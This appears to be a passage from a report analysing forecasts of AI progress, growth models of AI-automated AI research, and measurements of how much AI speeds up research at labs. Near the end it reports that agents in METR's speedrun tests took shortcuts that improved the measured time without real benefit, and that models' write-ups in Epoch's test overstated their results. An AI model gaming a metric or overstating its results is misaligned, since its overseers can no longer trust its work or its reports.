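Each day in the table is 24 hours long. Hobbs and colleagues define a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. METR's original paper counts a month as about 167 hours of work, which is roughly eight doublings from 39 minutes. The 24 days in the continuing scenario are therefore 576 hours, or almost three and a half months of full-time work.

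The three scenarios in which the horizon keeps growing imply a horizon of between about 8 and 12 hours by November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is more than twice the top of that range. It is also less than one doubling short of the slowing scenario's marker for 2030 and nearly seven times the stalling scenario's, so if progress stalled now, it would do so at a much higher level than the stalling scenario describes.

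The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since 2025 and its estimates are imprecise. Lee gives GPT-5 a horizon of 3 hours, which would raise the top of the range to about 15 hours, still well short of 27. Hobbs and colleagues also plotted their scenarios at 80 percent reliability, where GPT-5's horizon was only 26 minutes. The 27-hour horizon is for 50 percent reliability, so it cannot be compared with that chart.

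Time horizons estimated from real work are much shorter. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour internal research tasks, which implies a 50 percent horizon of around three hours or less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening.

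Naam is right about the level, but growth at OpenAI has not been slow. Agents succeeded on 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours in October, compared with 23 percent of tasks of two to four hours in March. Unless the mix of tasks changed a lot, the task length they could handle at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. That is close to the continuing scenario's pace, though from a much lower base.

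Progress has also been uneven, which a single marker does not show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The software marker is ahead of schedule, but the continuing and accelerating scenarios also describe AI that learns on the job and pursues open-ended goals, and those broader descriptions are much further from a clear test.

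The scenarios also depend heavily on small assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent speed-up in the accelerating scenario "relatively arbitrary". The scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30 percent speed-up and in 2034 with a 3 percent speed-up. They note that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off, which none of the four curves shows.

The British government's scenarios are more recent. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, came out in June and describes five futures built from six uncertainties, such as AI capability, adoption and international cooperation. They fall into three groups:

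- **Progress slows.** AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks.
- **Progress continues.** AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks.
- **Progress takes off.** AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

Like Hobbs and colleagues, GO-Science gives no likelihoods. But progress does not stop in any of its scenarios, and one of its main findings is that capabilities will keep increasing. Progress is slower in two of the scenarios. In one, few organisations adopt AI and disruption is small. In the other, cheap and widely available models still displace many workers. A slowdown at the frontier would not necessarily mean that AI has little effect on the economy, because companies could keep finding uses for existing models for years.

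### Odds of acceleration and deliberate pacing

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts from 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up, and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

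When both groups assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5 percent. So most of the disagreement between the groups was about whether AI would become that capable.

Low odds of a threefold acceleration do not imply high odds of a slowdown. Someone who gives acceleration 8 percent could expect AI progress to keep its present pace, double it or stall, and the study's questions did not distinguish among these expectations. The twofold speed-up at Anthropic would not count as a threefold acceleration, and METR measured it on a different scale. The medians are only suggestive, because the study had 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

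Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose. Growth models do not predict this, because they derive research effort from populations, budgets and profits and do not account for laws that restrict it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace. In November 2026 he outlined legislation that might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. If such models arrived every six months and the full wait were added to each cycle, progress would slow by a quarter to a third. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers could do other research while they waited. Regulators would also need a measure of progress to enforce a pace. OpenAI has proposed one based on how well its models predict text after pretraining, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, but it would miss improvements made later in training,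 where forecasters in METR's pilot thought progress was most likely to accelerate.

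## Growth models in which AI systems do the research

The equation for new ideas treats research effort as an outside input, which governments and companies set by deciding how many people to hire and how many chips to buy. If AI systems do some of the research, better AI also adds to research effort, which in turn helps produce better AI. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Other economists have since applied their approach to AI research itself. These models still include diminishing returns, but a strong enough feedback loop can outweigh them.

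### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed, and that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by f percent because better AI systems get more research done. Research effort is then proportional to A^f, and the equation becomes

new ideas per year = c × A^(φ + λf)

The loop has the same effect as a higher φ. Growth accelerates if φ + λf is greater than one. Since r is λ / (1 − φ), this is the same as

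r × f > 1

If AI systems could do all the research, f would be about one, because algorithms twice as efficient would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The condition is then that r exceeds one. With an r of 0.8, fully automated research on a fixed number of chips would still slow down. An intelligence explosion therefore does not necessarily follow from building a machine that can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

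A loop can also speed up progress without being self-sustaining. Suppose r × f is 0.5. If outside inputs stop growing, growth takes twice as long to halve as it would without the loop. If outside inputs instead add n a year to the growth of research effort, total research effort grows at n + f × g, and the steady growth rate is

g = r × n / (1 − r × f)

When r × f is 0.5, this is twice the rate without the loop. Progress would speed up for a while and then settle at the higher rate. A loop well short of self-sustaining could therefore produce the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

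### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues split f into two elasticities, which gives the condition

r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last elasticity is then about 6.5, based on how models' index scores rise with their training compute. This estimate assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, which may be wrong if some algorithms help mainly at large scale.

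An elasticity of 6.5 means that one extra index point requires about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. With an r of one, that requires about 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point of capability adds at least 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

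Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude in a staff survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

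The table shows how the result changes with r and with the size of the gain. In the last row, the fourfold gain applies only to the work of staff, who account for a third of research spending. Total research effort then rises by a factor of the cube root of 4, or about 1.6.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra research effort needed per index point | 19% | 15% | 7% |
| Product of the three terms, fourfold gain | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
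| Product, twofold gain | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Product, fourfold gain for staff only | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The product exceeds one only with both the highest r and the fourfold gain across all research. So the loop was probably not self-sustaining over this period, though the uncertainty about r is large enough on its own to change that conclusion.

The estimate is also an average, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If research productivity had risen by only 20 percent over the first 8 of the 16 points, the rest of a fourfold gain would have come in the last 8, at about 15 percent per point, which is the threshold for an r of one.

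Another way to estimate the missing elasticity is to start from what companies spend on running AI systems for research. According to older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running more copies of an existing one, an extra index point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the AI researchers' share of the budget. To reach 15 percent per point, AI researchers would have to take up between half and all of research spending. With an r of 2.1, a quarter to a half would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the AI researchers' share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, though OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding suggests that it's rising quickly.

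### Links between research sectors

Better AI can also help people design chips, and better chips can run more AI systems to do research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. In this model, growth can accelerate even if no single sector could accelerate by itself.

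For example, suppose that 1 percent better software raises the flow of new software ideas by 0.8 percent, and 1 percent better chips raise the flow of new chip ideas by 0.6 percent. Each sector on its own falls short of the threshold of one, by 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. Suppose also that a 1 percent improvement in either sector raises the flow of new ideas in the other by 0.3 percent. In the two-sector test that Cunningham and colleagues give, growth accelerates if the product of these cross-effects is greater than the product of the shortfalls. Here the products are 0.09 and 0.08, so growth in both sectors accelerates.

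A second loop runs through the economy, since higher output pays for more research. A version of this already happens when a better model brings an AI company revenue and investment, which the company spends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. These economic loops are also easier to interrupt. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

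Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that technology becomes infinite in finite time. This result is best read as extremely fast growth until something outside the model stops it.

The assumption of 5 percent is modest, but the assumption that software research is fully automated is very strong, so the six years cannot be used to predict when an acceleration would begin. The result is also compatible with the finding that today's loop is too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of AI systems that still leave much of the work to people.

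### Chips for experiments

An AI company that automated all its researchers would still have to test ideas in experiments, which take computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine how far extra thinking can replace that computing power. For example, better researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

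The key number is the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs increases its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. Either input can largely replace the other when σ is above one, but if σ is below one, adding more of only one input helps less and less. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which AI progress would accelerate once AI can fully replace human researchers, with the number of chips fixed.

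| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above one | r > 1 |
| σ equal to one | r × (labour's share of research spending) > 1 |
| σ below one | φ > 1 |

The middle condition is much harder to meet than the first. In a forum comment, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labour's share of that spending is about 41 percent, so r would have to be greater than 2.4. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an acceleration by themselves.

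The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily.

Whitfill and Wu then counted only experiments near full scale, because researchers may need larger experiments as models grow. A company with ten times as many chips and models ten times as large can run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments. The estimate of σ becomes −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

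So the same data support both a strong loop and almost no loop, depending on whether researchers need raw compute or experiments near full scale. The data also consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong.

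The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one puts σ below one, where their condition for acceleration is far stricter.

### Unlimited labour with limited chips

Suppose a typical improvement in an AI company's algorithms takes 12 weeks, 4 for thinking and coding and 8 for experiments. If the company then gets unlimited free AI labour, the thinking and coding take no time, but the experiments still take 8 weeks. Research becomes 1.5 times as fast (12 / 8), and more or faster AI researchers would not speed it up further.

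If salaries had been a third of the research budget, the company could now spend that money on chips and have 1.5 times as much compute for experiments. Each improvement would then take about 5.3 weeks (8 / 1.5), and research would be 2.25 times as fast as at the start, which is still a finite gain.

If r is one, a permanent 1.5-fold increase in research effort eventually makes algorithmic efficiency 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples every year, that gain equals about four and a half months of progress.

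In this example, σ is 0.5. The next table shows the largest possible gain in research effort from unlimited labour at other values of σ, again with chips fixed and staff initially a third of spending.

| σ | Largest gain in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.61 | 1.9-fold |
| 0.8 | 5-fold |
| 0.9 | 38-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

When φ is below one, a σ below one therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large, fast one. If σ is 0.9, close to Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate for raw compute, the limit would leave room for more than three years' worth of progress at the recent pace. If σ is 0.5, the AI researchers' ability would make little difference.

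### Tasks that only people can do

Like a shortage of chips, research tasks that AI cannot do are a bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as many tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and asks how much faster a field would advance for the same budget.

In the main example, σ between tasks is 0.5 and machines take up a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. The arithmetic is the same as in the 12-week example, with people's tasks in place of the experiments. Some machine tasks depend on equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, which doesn't improve just because AI does. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

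Automating more tasks helps far more than making machines better at the tasks they already do. If machine productivity were unlimited, the maximum speed-up would rise to fourfold if AI took over a quarter of people's tasks, ninefold if it took over half, and 225-fold if it took over 90 percent. Even with unlimited productivity, then, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over a little more than half of people's tasks. If it takes over 80 percent, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as before to reach a tenfold speed-up.

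Benjamin Jones bases the value of 0.5 partly on earlier work that estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Those estimates come from differences between people in research teams, so they may not apply to AI. Economics also provides some indirect evidence. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but the field has not advanced at anything like that rate. Jones expects much larger gains, however, in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research is partly software design but also depends heavily on experiments.

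Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In models of the whole economy calibrated to the history of automation, weak links make growth accelerate very slowly even after machines have taken over most tasks, because the tasks people still do limit total output and people improve slowly at them. Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasize full automation for the same reason.

Weak links matter less if AI keeps taking them over. In Benjamin Jones's example, each halving of people's share of tasks quadruples the maximum speed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

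Tadepalli tries to measure this for AI research, and objects to models that add all researchers into one number. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can become more efficient, which lets a company run more AI researchers on its chips, and more capable, which lets AI do a larger share of research tasks. Neither kind of improvement can replace the other.

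A self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold back progress, while improving capability alone makes the company spread the same AI labour over more tasks, so its total supply of researchers stops growing. AI doesn't have to do every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

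Tadepalli estimates the pace of automation from METR's time horizon. If the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli expresses improvements in capability and efficiency as returns, both of which must exceed one. The estimates are 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs.

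Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an acceleration. The inputs come from noisy historical data, and METR's tasks may be a poor sample of AI research. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so the figure does not reflect the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. A more reliable finding is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also affects the result more than all the other inputs combined. An acceleration occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

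### Limits to parallel research

The usual equation puts no upper limit on how fast research can go. With a λ of one half, a million times as many researchers would make discoveries a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times.

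AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and a company with more chips can run more experiments at once without finishing any single one sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools that let many researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, limits progress.

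If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual condition for an acceleration still holds. If they improve more slowly than the supply of researchers grows but faster than the technology itself, growth still accelerates, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Estimates of r cannot distinguish these cases, because human research teams have never grown fast enough to test the limit.

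AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with all the information earlier ones have gathered, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell still thinks that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, and sees the limit mainly as a reason to distrust forecasts of when it would happen. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and record when extra agents stop helping.

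Training each new generation of models can take months. Forethought expects this and the shortage of compute for experiments to slow progress, but thinks developers could plausibly work around both. It believes the first systems able to automate all AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even on the same chips.

### Acceleration in narrow abilities

The loop requires AI systems to get better at improving algorithms, but not at running a business or caring for patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which contribute to AI research, from broad ones, which contribute to the economy. Only the narrow capabilities appear in their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate.

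Algorithms are unusually well suited to automated improvement because a program can often check quickly whether a new version is faster or more accurate. More efficient algorithms might add less and less to broad capabilities in work that is harder to check, even while they continue to speed up AI research.

For example, suppose that algorithmic efficiency starts growing twice as fast, but each percent of extra efficiency adds only half as much to broad capabilities as before. Broad capabilities would then improve no faster than before. Scores on a coding test might start rising much faster with no visible change in national productivity growth.

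Progress in narrow capabilities could still spread to broad ones. An AI system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning on the job, which would help with almost any kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, but they have no estimate of how much progress would spread from one to the other.

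### Temporary accelerations

Changes in the elasticities can also make an acceleration temporary. AI will probably help with some parts of model development more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts".

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If they cut its cost tenfold, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Another tenfold cut lowers the total only to $50.5 million. Efficiency may grow faster and faster at first, but once the other process accounts for nearly all the cost, further progress on the automated one hardly lowers the total.

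Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Such programs are easy to test, so AI may improve them early and then reach that limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's experiments on speeding up the training of a small language model, in which AI agents found cheap improvements at first but gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars per run.

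A shortage of compute could end an acceleration in the same way. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if experiments and insight complement each other, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Whitfill adds that σ may change. If it started above one and fell as AI labour became abundant, progress would accelerate for a while and then slow down.

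The growth rate would fall at the end of such a spurt, but the algorithms would still be much better than if the acceleration had never happened. A new spurt could begin if AI systems learned to improve the part that had been holding them back, or if the company bought enough chips to run the experiments its AI researchers had been waiting for.

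## Measurements of current AI progress and of AI systems doing research

AI progress had not slowed by November 2026 on the measures researchers follow most closely, and on several it had sped up. AI systems also do some of the work of AI research. Estimates of how much they help range from a loss of time to a twelvefold gain, partly because researchers have measured very different things.

### Time horizons and capability indices

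The table compares METR's successive estimates of how fast time horizons grow. The last row is the November estimate by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, tasks introduced in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

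Some of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, since the two middle rows cover the same period. The best systems had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks 20 months later. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, which is slower than the November estimate but still much faster than a doubling every seven months.

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. As METR (2026) explains in its February progress report, most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When a system passes nearly all of them, its horizon is longer than the longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate from a few failures.

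The statistical method then matters more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20 percent for recent systems and by less for older ones. This hardly changes the trend, because horizons that double every 3.6 months make up the difference in about five weeks. Sampling error is more serious, because the interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee cites for one model covers more than a year of progress at that pace.

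In an independent check, Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without outside tools. That result is weak evidence of steady progress, because Epoch had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models. Epoch also warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

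The roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic comes from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. All of these figures are above one, so the index shows no slowdown, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

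The apparent acceleration also depends on which models are included and which period serves as the baseline. METR included three unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with only public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Infobae reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

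In 2025, someone who looked only at how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining might have concluded that AI progress had nearly stopped. OpenAI has published this measure, and according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 was little better on it than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Yet OpenAI's models improved enormously over that period, almost entirely through post-training and reasoning. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3.

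The popular measures have the opposite weakness of favouring tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. Naam writes that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents could handle with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. The task length still grew, though, and METR's trend is very steep, so this isn't evidence of a slowdown either.

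### Fast progress with diminishing returns

AI progress can accelerate even when research has diminishing returns. If a company triples its research effort in a year and its software starts improving twice as fast, its research productivity has still fallen by a third.

Research inputs in AI have been growing about that fast, and one of them, coding agents, much faster. OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year per researcher. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but agents are no longer a minor input.

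METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. The main remaining candidate is AI's own contribution, which several groups have tried to measure more directly.

### How much faster people work with AI

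Randomized trials give the most reliable evidence about individual productivity. In 2025, METR researchers Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent.

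Because assignment was random, easier tasks cannot explain the difference. But the trial covers early-2025 tools and people who already knew their code thoroughly and had relatively little to gain from AI. It is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Its more lasting result is that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

METR's later trial suggested a speed-up, but it had a selection problem. Many developers kept tasks out of the trial if they did not want to do them without AI, so it probably missed some of the largest gains. METR has since explored other methods, such as using transcripts of agents' work to estimate the time saved. Those estimates can be too high, because people give agents some jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

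Surveys avoid the selection problem but depend on people's own judgment. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Cunningham and colleagues put the self-reported gain at 1.4-fold to twofold. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about fourfold in the survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, they put the gain from the latest model as high as 12-fold. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers.

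Anthropic's staff may have better tools and more practice than other technical workers, but they have a stake in the product. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

Measures of output don't rely on opinions, but they can mislead in other ways. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

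Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and they may favour work by other copies of Claude. The figure measures the share of work, which can differ greatly from the share of progress. If people used to do that 26 percent themselves and now spend the time on the rest, the same staff can do about 1.35 times as much work. This calculation excludes any help from Claude with the other 74 percent.

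OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. In a separate question about staff, the median answer was 40 percent of the team. If the remaining 60 percent can do as much with agents as the full team can without them, agents multiply each person's work by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

The table converts each figure into a gain in total research effort, again assuming that staff account for a third of research spending.

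| Evidence | Gain in people's work | Gain in total research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of work at Anthropic | 1.35-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Survey of technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold | 1.1- to 1.3-fold |
| OpenAI researchers' trade for staff | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Anthropic staff survey | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic staff polls, highest answer | 12-fold | 2.3-fold |

OpenAI researchers' answers about compute fit this calculation fairly well. If compute is the other two thirds of spending, losing 30 percent of it would reduce research by about as much as agents would increase it with a 1.3-fold gain.

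Most of these gains are too small to account for METR's finding at Anthropic. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. With a λ of one, research effort would have to be 1.7 times as high, which requires roughly a fivefold gain in people's work. With a λ of one half, the required gain is about 25-fold. If some progress came from larger training runs, the required gain would be larger, because algorithms would have to account for all of the acceleration.

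AI may therefore do more than save people's time, for example by helping them choose better experiments. The benchmark index may instead exaggerate real improvement, which METR considers possible, or the 80 percent may be too high. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

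### Complete research projects

AI agents do much worse when they have to carry out research from start to finish. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models that had already seen the method did better, but even they did not fully solve the task.

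In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from human projects that were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers from those projects rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show that an agent can complete the technical work of a project without producing research that experts accept.

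METR found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks, which may seem inconsistent with the results above. Cunningham and colleagues report similar findings from companies' own tests, where models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem but often failed at complex debugging. An optimization problem comes with a goal and a score, so an agent can try many changes and keep whatever works. Someone inventing a new method has to decide what is worth trying and whether to stop after a disappointing early result.

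Success also varies between routine parts of the work. OpenAI estimates that its agents, working on their own, succeed at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent in launching them and 25 percent in writing code to run finished models.

The evidence on research judgment is mixed. Anthropic compared researchers' decisions with Claude's, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Choosing well at a single point in someone else's project is probably easier than planning a whole project. Agents also have trouble judging their own work. In Epoch's test, the models' write-ups overstated their results, so a company that relied on those write-ups would need people to check every claim.

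### Running out of easy improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a further limit in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D*. In their model, agents can quickly find the easy improvements, after which spending more on the same agents yields little.

Suppose that a training program has 100 possible improvements, each of which makes it 1 percent faster. An agent can find the 10 easiest for $200 each but cannot find the others at any price. People can find all of them for $2,500 each. The first $2,000 spent on the agent replaces $25,000 of human work, but spending another $2,000 on it finds no more improvements. If the first agent had already improved the program, a better agent that could find the 15 easiest would add only 5 more.

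A new agent would therefore produce another kind of growth spurt. Progress would continue only if each generation of agents made harder improvements than the last, or if new chips and model designs created new easy ones. Agents can look better in a short test on a new problem than they would over a year of research.

METR compared the value for money of AI agents and people by calculating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first use, in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements.

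METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work per 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then let AI agents spend up to $10,000 per run improving a version from March 2026.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped up the program by about 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that most only adjusted settings. The agents sometimes took shortcuts that improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice.

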